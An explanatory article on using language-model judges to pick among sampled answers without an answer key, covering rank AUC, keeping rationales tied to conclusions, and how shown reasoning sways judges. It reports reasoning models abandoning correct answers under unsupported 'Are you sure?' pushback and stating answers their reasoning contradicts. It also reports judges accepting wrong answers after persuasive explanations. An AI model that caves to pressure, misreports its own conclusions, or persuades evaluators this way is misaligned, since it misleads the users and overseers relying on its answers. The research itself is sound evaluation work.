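# Choosing among sampled answers with a judge that has no answer key

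## The task: picking one answer from several without an answer key

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the likely ones. Asking the same model the same question twice can therefore produce different reasoning and different answers. Many systems ask the question several times, perhaps eight or forty, and report one of the responses. One way to choose that response is to make another call to a language model, the *judge*, which reads the reasoning in each response and ranks the responses from best to worst. In label-blind judging, the judge does this without an answer key.

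The reason for sampling more than once is a matter of odds. Suppose a model gets a hard question right one time in four. If its attempts were independent, eight of them would include at least one correct answer about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its own plausible mistakes, so the true figure is usually lower. But even 90 percent is worth nothing to somebody who then picks a response at random: that person is still right one time in four. Experiments on open-ended tasks in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) show the same pattern. The average response in a batch scored about the same as a single response, however large the batch grew, while the response that a judge picked beat the single response by 7.8 points on average with four samples and by 17.2 with forty. (A third model did the scoring, so these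 are gains in that model's opinion.)

The simplest way to choose is to take the most common answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this with 40 sampled reasoning paths per question. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They presented the method as simpler than that of Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who trained a separate model, called a verifier, to assess solutions. A prompted judge also reads the solutions, but it needs no separate training.

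### One question from start to finish

Suppose a program gives a model the same multiple-choice question five times: how many days did February have in 1900, in the Gregorian calendar? The options are A (28), B (29), C (30) and D (31). Each response is a *candidate*, made up of a *rationale*, the reasoning text supporting an answer, and a *conclusion*, the final answer. The five candidates form the *pool*. The program then passes the pool to the judge, which orders the candidates as shown in the table.

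| Judge's rank | Rationale, in short | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, and 400 does not divide 1900. | A (28) |
| 2 | Every year that 4 divides is a leap year, and 4 divides 1900. | B (29) |
| 3 | No year ending in two zeros is a leap year, and 1900 ends in two zeros. | A (28) |
| 4 | 1896 was a leap year, and leap years always come four years apart. | B (29) |
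| 5 | The Olympics took place in 1900, and Olympic years are leap years. | B (29) |

The program's output now depends on its selection rule. *Majority vote* reports the most frequent conclusion in the pool, regardless of the judge's ranking, which here is B by three to two. *First-ranked selection* reports the conclusion of the candidate that the judge ranked first, which is A. The answer key lists A, because the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400. First-ranked selection is therefore correct where majority vote is not, but only because the invented judge happened to apply the 400 rule. If the judge had ranked first the candidate that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, first-ranked selection would also have reported B.

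*Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a pool, for a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose options can run from A to J. Of the eight candidates, three had no final answer that the scoring program could read, three answered A, one answered F and one answered J. The correct answer in the key is J, but a majority vote picks A. A judge could have got the question right only by choosing a candidate that no other candidate agreed with.

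Judges sometimes choose an answer that few candidates gave. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) built a solver for visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few solved grids and applying it to a new one. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on a wrong grid, 8 agreed on another wrong grid, and the judges picked the single correct candidate. However, the benchmark allows two guesses per puzzle, and the judges used the second to cover a rival reading of the rule. Land also cites the same puzzle elsewhere in the preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, as one where the majority was right, so the example is less clear-cut.

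### Three things to hide from a judge

"Blind" is an ambiguous word for a judge, because an experimenter can withhold at least three kinds of information, separately or together.

One is the *correctness label*, the mark from an answer key that shows whether a conclusion is right. Label-blind judging withholds this label from the judge, which would otherwise have nothing left to decide.

The candidates' conclusions can also be withheld from the judge. In the main ranking experiments of *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge received the question, the answer options and eight anonymous rationales in shuffled order, but not the option each candidate had chosen. Land's judges read each candidate's full reasoning and its output grid. Neither set of judges had the labels. Withholding the conclusions rarely hides them completely,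 since a rationale about leap years that ends "so February had 29 days" reveals the choice to any reader who can match 29 to option B.

A judge may also see which model or agent produced an answer and how many others agree with it. If it sees five candidates for B and one for A, it can pick B because B is more common, which takes extra computation to get the same result as a majority vote. Land's prompt lists candidates with identical grids as separate solutions, so his judges could count them. Ji and colleagues tried to prevent counting in a separate experiment on medical questions. Five agents answered independently, a program pooled their evidence on a board, and the final judge saw that board without agent names, answer counts or explicit links between pieces of evidence and answer options.

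On questions where the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, Ji and colleagues found that the evidence board still ended on the most frequent wrong answer 59.61 percent of the time. An open committee, whose agents read each other's signed answers and then revised their own, did so 73.25 percent of the time. Anonymity may not explain the whole difference, because the committee also held a second round of discussion and the board did not. Popularity can also still influence the judge after the counts are removed, because an argument that four agents made can appear on the board four times unless someone merges the duplicates.

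Researchers use the labels to score the judge's ranking after it is made, whatever information the judge was given. Ji and colleagues also used them earlier, to decide how many extra candidates a hard question needed, but the judge saw none of this. In real use there are no labels, so nobody can check the ranking of a given pool, and a user has to rely on how well the judge did on other questions that had an answer key.

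### Scoring a ranking: rank AUC

The usual score for such a ranking is *rank AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same pool. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate in which the correct one ranks higher.

The judge's order in the calendar example was correct, wrong, correct, wrong, wrong. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the three wrong ones makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The correct candidate in first place ranks above all three wrong ones, which gives three pairs in the right order. The correct candidate in third place ranks above two wrong ones, which gives two more. The rank AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, a perfectly inverted one scores 0, and shuffling the candidates gives 0.5 on average, which is why 0.5 counts as chance. A pool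 in which every candidate is right, or every candidate is wrong, has no such pairs and therefore no rank AUC.

A judge can agree well with the labels over a whole benchmark and still be useless for choosing among answers from the same pool. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows this with a small example. Four responses to one prompt have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge gives them all the same score. The program must then pick at random, so the expected quality of its pick is about 0.74, although the best response has quality 0.90. The same judge may give high scores to responses on easy prompts and low scores to responses on hard ones, which produces a respectable correlation with the labels across thousands of prompts. That correlation doesn't help with choosing among answers to one question, because every candidate in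 the pool answers the same question.

### Correct, sound and consistent

Ji and colleagues say that a label records whether the chosen answer matches the key, and does not establish that the rationale is free of logical errors. So there are three separate properties: whether the conclusion is correct, whether the rationale is sound, and whether the conclusion follows from the rationale.

The candidate based on the claim that no year ending in two zeros is a leap year has a correct conclusion, which follows from that claim. But the claim is false, since 2000 was a leap year. The candidate is labeled "correct" even though its rationale is bad.

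The "every year that 4 divides" candidate argues that every year that 4 divides is a leap year, that 4 divides 1900, and that February has 29 days in a leap year, so February 1900 had 29 days. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as *sound* if it is valid and its premises are also true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion. The candidate's argument is valid but not sound, because its first premise is false, and people who call such reasoning "sound" are praising its validity.

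A judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last will find nothing wrong with this candidate. To mark it down, the judge has to know something about calendars. Land had the same problem with his puzzles. He first tried a judge that scored candidates by whether their reasoning looked logically consistent, but dropped it because a candidate can reason from the solved examples without a logical error and still have the wrong rule for the new grid.

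The third property needs a slightly wider definition than validity, since few rationales are proofs. *Rationale-conclusion consistency* means that the rationale is an argument for the conclusion it comes with, whether or not either is right. The argument can have a gap in it and still count. Suppose the "400 does not divide 1900" rationale came with the letter B, because the model wrote the wrong letter in the final line or a program misread that line. The rationale would still be sound, but the conclusion would be wrong. If the key is right, a sound rationale can come with a wrong conclusion only through this kind of mismatch. Researchers can create the mismatch on purpose by moving rationales from one candidate to another. When Ji and colleagues did so, the judge's ranking fell to about chance.

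A bad argument may have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a judge that rejects every candidate whose rationale has a faulty premise will sometimes reject the right answer.

### Where the procedure can fail

According to Ji and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether the pool contains a correct answer, whether the judge can recognise it, and whether the selection rule acts on the judge's assessment. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a wrong final answer.

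Land's results suggest how often each kind of failure occurs in a strong system. His public test had 167 puzzle instances. For 23 of them, no candidate was correct, so no ranking of the candidates could have helped. The judges still solved one of the 23 by combining parts of several flawed grids into a new one, which his system permits. Of the 144 instances with a correct candidate, the system missed 17. The lack of a correct candidate therefore caused slightly more failures than bad selection.

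With small models the balance can be quite different. Ma and colleagues write final accuracy as the share of questions whose pool contains a correct answer, times the share of those on which the selector picks it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, their baseline had a correct answer in the pool for 19.2 percent of questions and picked it in 29.0 percent of those cases, for a final accuracy of 5.6 percent. On MMLU-Pro, repairing badly formed candidates raised the share of pools with a correct answer from 40.7 to 47.7 percent, but final accuracy fell from 23.6 to 22.8 percent because the selector picked a correct answer less often when the pool had one. Their selector was a trained verifier, not a prompted judge, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

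Their second factor runs recognition and selection together, and these can come apart. Go back to five candidates, two of them correct, and consider two rankings:

- correct, wrong, wrong, correct, wrong
- wrong, correct, correct, wrong, wrong

Each ranking puts four of the six pairs in the right order, for a rank AUC of 0.67, so by that measure the judge has recognised the correct candidates equally well in both. Choosing the top-ranked candidate gives the right answer from the first ranking and a wrong one from the second. A rule that also gave weight to second and third place could get the right answer from the second ranking, if the two correct candidates give the same answer and their combined weight exceeds that of the wrong candidate ranked first. Ji and colleagues tested rules of this kind on stored pools of candidates, and the best of them beat majority vote by about seven percentage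 points without changing the candidates or the judge's rankings.

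## Building the pool and keeping each rationale with its own conclusion

A judge that reads only rationales returns an ordering of labels, such as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The program then looks up the conclusion stored under label 3 and reports it. If that conclusion belongs to another rationale, the program will report a wrong answer even if the judge ranked the rationales perfectly, and nothing in the output will show the error.

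### Recording the pool

Ji and colleagues sent each question to the generating model in separate calls, with the randomness setting high enough to vary the responses. For more variety, each prompt named one answer option to consider, rotating the option from call to call, though the model could still choose a different one. They made 16 attempts per question and stopped there if these included at least two correct and six wrong answers. Otherwise they continued, up to 128 attempts if none of the first 16 was correct and up to 64 in other cases. This stopping rule needs an answer key, so it suits an experiment. A deployed system has to fix the number of attempts in advance or use some other signal to stop.

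The program stored each answer and its rationale as a single candidate. A multiple-choice response was valid only if its answer matched a legal option and its rationale was not empty. To build a pool, the program drew eight candidates, shuffled them and gave them anonymous identifiers. It accepted the judge's ranking only if every identifier appeared exactly once.

For the question about February 1900, a record along these lines might look like this (the entries are invented):

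| Identifier | Rationale, in short | Final line as written | Conclusion as read by the program | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3a | 400 does not divide 1900, so it was not a leap year. | Answer: A | A | valid |
| 9c1 | 4 divides 1900, so it was a leap year. | There were 29 days. | B | valid, matched by option text |
| b70 | 1900 ends in two zeros, so | (output stops) | none | invalid, no final answer |

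The raw final line is worth keeping alongside the answer the program extracted from it, because the extraction may be wrong. The log also keeps invalid candidates, with the reason each one is invalid, even though the judge never sees them. Without those entries, nobody could tell later whether a question had eight candidates because the program requested eight or because it requested sixteen and half were invalid.

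Storing each rationale and its conclusion in one record prevents a common programming error. Suppose a program keeps the rationales in one list and the conclusions in another, and matches them by position. If the third rationale is empty and a cleaning step deletes it from the first list only, every later rationale is matched with the conclusion of the candidate before it. The program doesn't crash, and each rationale still looks normal. Shuffling the two lists separately also mismatches rationales and conclusions.

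### When the reasoning and the reported answer differ

Careful storage can't help if the model reports an answer that its reasoning doesn't support. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied this in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they respond. The researchers asked a question and then challenged the model's answer eight times in a row. Some challenges only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or to what most people think, and two proposed a specific wrong option. None offered evidence. After each challenge, the researchers recorded whether the model's thinking had reached the correct option and whether its response gave that option.

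One question was where tonsillar tissue commonly occurs. The model first answered C, which matches the answer key. After a single "Are you sure?", it went through the options again in its thinking and concluded C, but gave D in its response.

The main measurement is how often a model's reasoning still ended at the correct option at its first flip, the first round in which a model that had begun with the right answer gave a wrong one. On 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B had 67 first flips with thinking switched on, and its reasoning ended at the correct option in 50.7 percent of them. With thinking switched off, it had 179 first flips, and the figure was 12.8 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 50.0 percent with thinking on and 14.6 percent with it off.

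Those percentages make the problem look more concentrated in thinking mode than it is, since the same 700 questions produced about 34 mismatched answers with thinking and about 23 without. Thinking made the model give in much less often, but when it did give in, its reasoning was more often still right. Li and colleagues treat the comparison as causal because the model and the questions were the same in both modes. But the model flipped on different sets of questions in the two modes, and those sets may contain different kinds of questions.

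They argue that the gap appears when a model produces its reasoning in a segment separate from the answer. GPT-OSS-20B, which also has such a segment, still had correct reasoning in 52.9 percent of its first flips on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B-it, which wrote its reasoning inside the response, had correct reasoning in 19.0 percent of its first flips on the general-knowledge set and 22.2 percent on MMLU-Pro. The pattern fits the argument, but each of these three figures is based on 21 flips or fewer.

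These results don't give a mismatch rate for ordinary sampling, where the program asks once and nobody pushes back. They matter more for systems whose agents revise their answers after reading one another's, since that is closer to the pressure in the experiment. The harm occurred mostly in rounds where the user named a wrong option. A neutral request to consider option C, like those in Ji and colleagues' prompts, is much weaker than a user insisting on C. Still, anyone who uses such prompts could easily check a sample of candidates for mismatches.

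### Missing and unreadable answers

A more ordinary break occurs when a response has no final answer that the program can read. Ma and colleagues audited a setup in which Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, wrote 16 responses per question, each at most 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Many responses hit this limit before reaching an answer. Others gave a number where the benchmark required a letter, or repeated parts of the instructions.

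Sometimes the error comes entirely from the program that reads the answers. In their archived scoring of one set of MMLU-Pro candidates, the program looked for numbers, and the system's final accuracy was 0.96 percent. When they read the same candidates as option letters, it was 23.6 percent.

Final accuracy is the product of *coverage*, how often the pool contains a readable correct answer, and *conversion*, how often the selector then picks it. The researchers repaired the pools with fixed rules that completed unfinished responses, put answers into the required form, and removed duplicates and leftover instructions. On GPQA Diamond, coverage rose from 19.2 to 45.5 percent and conversion from 29.0 to 42.2 percent, so final accuracy rose from 5.6 to 19.2 percent.

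That is a large gain from a very low start. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would get about 25 percent right, more than the system scored before or after the repair. The repair also had the model write four further completions of up to 160 tokens for each question, so some of the new coverage may come from those extra attempts rather than from reformatting.

Unreadable candidates can hurt a prompted judge more than they hurt a majority vote. On the unrepaired GPQA pools, a 32-billion-parameter judge reached 6.6 percent, while majority vote reached 16.7 percent. Much of the gap is probably because a vote ignores candidates without a readable answer, while a judge can rank one of them first. After the repair, the judge reached 23.2 percent and majority vote 19.7 percent, so leaving broken candidates in the pool may make a useful judge look worse than a vote.

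On MMLU-Pro, the same repair lowered final accuracy by 0.85 points, because conversion fell from 58.0 to 47.8 percent. In a separate analysis with majority vote, the repaired pools contained a correct answer on 1,620 questions where the old pools had none, but the vote picked it on only 261 of them. On another 784 questions, the repaired pool lost the correct answer that the old pool contained. The pool described earlier, in which J was correct and A won the vote, is one of the repaired pools.

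Constrained decoding can also make the model give a legal answer, by letting it produce only tokens that fit a required form, such as an option letter. In a new experiment on GPQA, this gave 29.8 percent accuracy, compared with 23.2 percent for the repair rules and 17.2 percent with neither. Compared with using neither, constrained decoding raised coverage from 20.7 to 75.3 percent but lowered conversion from 82.9 to 39.6 percent.

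Much of that coverage may be luck. Eight blind guesses among four options would include the correct letter about 90 percent of the time. In this experiment the model continued from the same opening text with and without the constraint, so a forced letter could follow reasoning that had never reached an answer. Such a candidate has a readable answer, and it counts toward coverage if that answer is correct, even though the rationale doesn't support it.

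### Evidence pooled without its answers

Some systems deliberately separate rationales from their conclusions. In their medical experiment, Ji and colleagues did this with the evidence board described earlier, whose final judge had to work out which option each statement favoured. Their open committee kept its agents' answers with the evidence.

Each system ran three times on 2,450 questions, or 7,350 runs per system. The last column compares each system's accuracy with that of majority vote and gives the 95 percent confidence interval.

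| System | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to one answer | Difference from majority vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.00 | |
| Majority vote of five | 41.06% | 4.96 | |
| Evidence board | 41.89% | 6.07 | +0.83 (−0.05 to 1.74) |
| Open committee | 42.20% | 10.73 | +1.14 (0.42 to 1.90) |

The committee beat the board by 0.31 points, or about 23 runs out of 7,350. This gap can't be attributed to unlinking evidence from answers alone, because the two systems differ in too many other ways. Only the committee held a second round, in which agents also saw one another's confidence scores, and its final judge received the valid responses from both rounds. Unlinking may have had no effect if the second round helped the committee, or it may have lowered the board's score by more than 0.31 points if the second round hurt the committee by spreading popular errors. The confidence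 intervals don't settle this, since each compares a system with majority vote rather than the board with the committee.

A cleaner experiment would show the same judge the same five first-round responses in two forms, once as whole candidates and once as loose evidence, with everything else fixed. Until somebody runs that comparison on the board, it is safer to store the link between each rationale and its conclusion, even if the judge doesn't see it, because the program can't reliably rebuild a link it has discarded.

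### Rationales that do not lead to the answer

A model can also give a correct, readable answer after a rationale that has little bearing on it. Training may be one cause, because reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards gives a model a reward when its final answer is right, whatever reasoning came before. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured its reasoning before and after.

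One measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, tests how much a reader could get from the rationale alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the rationale, and a second model tries to answer twice, once with the question and once without. The rationale scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Average sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks during training. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the trained model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan that skipped the intermediate matrices.

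The other measure, *causal importance of reasoning*, tests whether the model used its own rationale. The researchers cut the rationale off at successive points and compared the probability of the final answer at each point with its probability given the full rationale. If the answer was already as likely after the first few words, the rest of the rationale had little effect. This measure fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, close to its minimum of zero.

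A rationale can have low causal importance and still match its conclusion in the sense that matters for a pool. A model may settle on 28 days at once and then write a good argument for 28 days, and the judge can still assess that argument. Low sufficiency is the more relevant warning. A rationale that consists only of "apply the operations in order and read off the result" doesn't support any answer in the pool over another, so it gives the judge nothing to rank.

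The problem can be reduced. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a small number of worked rationales from a stronger model, then applied the same reward for correct answers. With 64 examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without them. These results come from small models solving puzzles, and they don't measure how often a current frontier model writes an empty rationale. They do show that a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee usable rationales. Larger accuracy gains tended to come with larger gains in sufficiency, but sufficiency fell on 63 percent of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points. Anyone choosing a generator for a judged pool should therefore check its rationales as well as its accuracy.

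### Checking candidates for a mismatch

The check that takes the least work uses an extractor, a model that receives only the rationale and outputs its conclusion. The program then compares this with the stored conclusion. Li and colleagues gave their extractor the reasoning and the list of allowed answer letters, but not the question or answer key, and it returned a letter or N for "no clear conclusion". They ran GPT-4o on a sample of its cases as a second check. On 100 cases where the extractor had found correct reasoning and a wrong answer, GPT-4o returned the same letter 86 times, N 13 times and a different letter once. On 100 cases where both reasoning and answer were correct, it never returned N, so the mismatched rationales were somewhat less clear as a group.

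An extractor returns the conclusion stated in a rationale, which may not be the one the reasoning supports. If the reasoning in a rationale leads to 28 days but the last line is "so the answer is B", and B is a different option, the extractor will probably return B and report no mismatch. It can also fail on a clear rationale that never mentions a letter. For example, it can't match "February had 28 days" to one of the letters A to D unless it also has the text of the options.

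An entailment model checks whether one text supports another. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used one in training. When a model's statement contained the right answer, the reward rose by half a point if the cited documents supported the statement and fell by half a point if they did not. To check a pool of sampled answers, the program would supply the question and each rationale as the supporting text, and that rationale's conclusion as the claim. The paper reports gains in the trained models' answers and citations, which don't show how well an entailment model would catch a mismatched rationale. An entailment model can also pass a bad rationale that contains "the answer is B", because those words alone support the claim that the answer is B. The program should remove such sentences first.

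The most involved check uses a verifier, which reads the rationale with the stated answer removed and tries to derive the answer itself. The program then compares the verifier's answer with the candidate's conclusion. The sufficiency score of Yu and colleagues omits this comparison and checks only whether the verifier's two answers match each other. A rationale that leads the verifier to A both times therefore scores 1 even if its candidate reported B. The score can also reward a rationale for repeating the question, so the researchers added a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question.

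The harder problem is that a capable verifier may answer from its training instead of the rationale. For example, it might receive the February question and the rationale that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Following the rationale gives 29 days, which matches the candidate's conclusion. But the verifier may apply the 400 rule, answer 28 and mark the candidate as inconsistent, when it is only wrong. The verifier is then judging correctness instead of consistency, and may well make the same mistakes as the first judge. Hiding the question reduces this problem, but some rationales are adequate only alongside the question. One that shows only that 1900 was not a leap year doesn't give a number of days by itself.

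### Dropping, repairing or flagging

Dropping every candidate that fails a check is simple, and it may be the only option for a response with no recoverable answer, but it is risky for the rest. Where mismatches are rare, even a good check will flag many sound candidates. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are mismatched, and an extractor finds 17 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. About 10 of the 27 candidates it flags are sound. If one of those 10 was the only correct candidate in its pool, no selection rule can recover the answer after it is dropped. Dropping candidates also changes the vote. In the five-candidate example, where B led A by three to two, removing the candidate with the Olympics argument would produce a tie.

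Repairing a recorded answer is safest when the raw text makes clear what the model concluded. If the final line reads "There were 29 days" and the program recorded no answer, filling in the matching option, B, changes nothing the model wrote. Having the program write every conclusion in the same form also removes a source of noise. When Ma and colleagues changed only the words that introduced the final answer, their selector's choice changed on 9.9 percent of the eligible questions, with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

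Rewriting answers to agree with their rationales did more harm than good when Li and colleagues tested it. They had the model regenerate its response to fit the conclusion that the extractor had found. On the general-knowledge questions, 56 percent of these interventions did harm and 13 percent corrected an error. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 35 and 19 percent. They attribute the harm to pressure in the conversation, since the reasoning by then contained both the correct option and the wrong one the user had suggested. An ordinary pool has no such pressure, so the result may not carry over. A program could instead overwrite the answer letter without regenerating the response. That would help when the reasoning is right and the letter wrong, and do harm in the opposite case. Li and colleagues recorded both cases, and a system's builder would have to measure which is more common in that system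 on labelled questions.

Flagging therefore seems the better default for a readable candidate whose rationale and conclusion appear to disagree. The program leaves the candidate unchanged and stores the extracted conclusion in an extra field. It can then run the selection with and without the flagged candidates, or request a fresh sample if the judge ranks one of them first. This takes some storage and a little more code, but it lets the program decide later how to treat the candidate.

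The program should save a copy of the pool before making any change to it. Ma and colleagues can no longer run a new paired test of their 0.85-point fall on MMLU-Pro because the original, unrepaired half of that comparison is unavailable.

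## Deciding whether the judge sees the answer, the rationale or both

After storing each rationale with its conclusion, the program writes a prompt for the judge that can include the conclusions, the rationales or both. A rationale gives the judge something to check, but a plausible rationale for a wrong answer can also persuade the judge. Two studies from 2026 measured how often that happens. In both, judges accepted or rejected single answers, so the results need some adapting before they apply to a ranking.

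### What speaks for each option

If the judge in the February 1900 example received only the conclusions, its input would be A, B, A, B and B. It could decide between 28 and 29 days from its own knowledge of the calendar, and it might detect that B is more common. It could not prefer the candidate that applies the 400 rule to the one that gets the same answer from a false rule about zeros, since both appear as "A". This option takes the least compute, and no bad argument can mislead the judge. But a judge that can't work out the answer itself gets no help from the candidates, and the program might as well merge the duplicates and give it a two-option question.

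Ji and colleagues showed rationales alone in their main rankings. This keeps candidates with the same conclusion distinct and removes differences in the wording of the final line, which can affect a selector's choice. But it does little to hide the conclusion, even if the program deletes any sentence that states it. For example, a reader who sees "400 does not divide 1900, so it was not a leap year" can easily infer that February had 28 days. The better a rationale supports its conclusion, the easier the conclusion is to infer.

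A judge that sees only the rationales also can't catch a recording error, such as the letter B stored with the sound rationale about the 400 rule. If it saw the letter too, it could notice the mismatch and rank the candidate lower.

That is the main argument for showing the judge both answers and rationales, and the extra conclusions add only a few tokens. In a test by Ji and colleagues on pools where incorrect candidates outnumbered correct ones, showing both gave a rank AUC of 0.684, compared with 0.654 for answers alone and 0.655 for rationales alone.

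*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) also discusses the more basic question of whether the reasoning should affect the verdict at all. If the task is to say whether the final answer is correct, a judge that followed its instructions strictly could ignore how the model got there. But reasoning can be evidence about the answer, though it is lopsided because flawed reasoning may still end in a correct answer. Tu and colleagues also doubt that a judge unable to assess an answer can assess the reasoning for it, since checking several steps usually takes more ability than checking one result.

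### Adding reasoning to an accept-or-reject verdict

Tu and colleagues tested this with four generators, ten judges and four datasets. The generators were three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two datasets had factual questions and two had maths problems, and the team sampled 500 questions from each dataset.

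Each judge assessed the same answer with and without the generator's reasoning. It had to say "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection here means only that the judge was not sure. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

On Natural Questions, a set of single-fact questions, the smallest generator, Qwen3-8B, answered only 23.2 percent correctly. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers, it accepted 57.8 percent without the reasoning and 88.0 percent with it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also shown the reasoning, the share it accepted fell from 43.0 to 18.8 percent, and the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent.

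The paper also gives an "overconfidence" figure for each judge. This must be the percentage of all answers that were wrong but accepted, because it adds up to 100 with agreement and the opposite error. The paper instead defines it as the proportion of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which can be calculated by dividing the figure by the percentage of answers that were wrong. For Qwen3-8B, 76.8 percent of the answers were wrong. Its overconfidence figure was 38.2 percent without reasoning, so it accepted 38.2/76.8, or about half, of the wrong answers. With reasoning the figure was 65.8 percent, so it accepted 65.8/76.8, or about 86 percent.

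The same conversion makes Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement look less impressive. It went from accepting 29 percent of wrong answers to accepting 8 percent, but from rejecting 9 percent of correct answers to rejecting 44 percent. Because 76.8 percent of the answers were wrong, a judge could raise its agreement with the truth just by rejecting more of them, and would have reached 76.8 percent by rejecting them all. The gain also did not recur with the larger Qwen3 generators. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement stayed at 77.2 percent on Qwen3-14B's answers and fell from 73.0 to 70.4 percent on Qwen3-32B's.

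A high share of correct answers can make a lenient judge look better than it is in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 94 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's agreement as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but it was then accepting 99 percent of all answers, including about 26 of the 30 wrong ones.

A set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers avoids this problem. Tu and colleagues built one from 140 answers to competition maths problems. Qwen3-14B accepted 24 of the 70 wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 61 when it also saw the reasoning. Its agreement with the correct labels fell from 80.0 to 56.4 percent. GPT-4o accepted one wrong answer without the reasoning and six with it, and its agreement fell from 95.7 to 90.0 percent.

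An example from Natural Questions suggests how reasoning can mislead a weak judge. Asked about the woman in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", the generator placed the song on the wrong album and reasoned consistently from there to the wrong name, so a judge that didn't know the album had little reason to object. Reasoning can also expose an error. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, the generator answered 1958 but mentioned in its reasoning that some sources gave 1957, the answer in the key. The stronger judges rejected 1958 after reading this hint, which the bare answer doesn't contain.

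Even stronger judges became less reliable when they saw the reasoning of a stronger generator. Tu and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test with answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, 46.4 percent of which were correct. Seeing the reasoning lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 88.0 to 51.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 90.0 to 55.8 percent. GPT-4o accepted 17 percent of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87 percent with it. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looked plausible and well structured even when it was wrong, but they did not test this separately.

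In a further test on Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4 percent of its own answers when it judged them immediately after giving them. It accepted about the same share, 61.7 percent, in a separate call that included the reasoning, but 53.7 percent when it saw only the answers.

### Plausible explanations for fixed answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of explanation while keeping the answer fixed. Their benchmark, JUPE, uses questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. GPT-5.4 mini answered all 180 questions in the main set and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

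Each answer appeared both without an explanation and with several kinds of explanation, all written by GPT-5.4 mini. One was the reasoning that had produced the answer. Another was a plain justification, written after the model was given the answer and told to explain why it was right. A third was a deliberately persuasive version, using 41 techniques including expert endorsement, flattery and threats.

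| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when the judge saw a plain justification and by 13.8 when it saw the original reasoning. Persuasive justifications lowered it no further than plain ones, so filtering manipulative language out of a pool of sampled answers would leave the main effect in place.

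The presence of text alone doesn't explain the drop. Cai and colleagues also tried a generic explanation, with phrases about "key visual elements" but nothing specific to the question. It made the judges slightly stricter on average, while explanations borrowed from another question made them much stricter.

Judges accepted between 36 and 39 percent of the wrong answers that they themselves had labelled "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 percent when the explanation was empty. Knowing the answer gave them limited protection. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges averaged 93.2 percent accuracy when they answered for themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered the share of deliberately wrong answers they rejected from about 84 to 77 percent.

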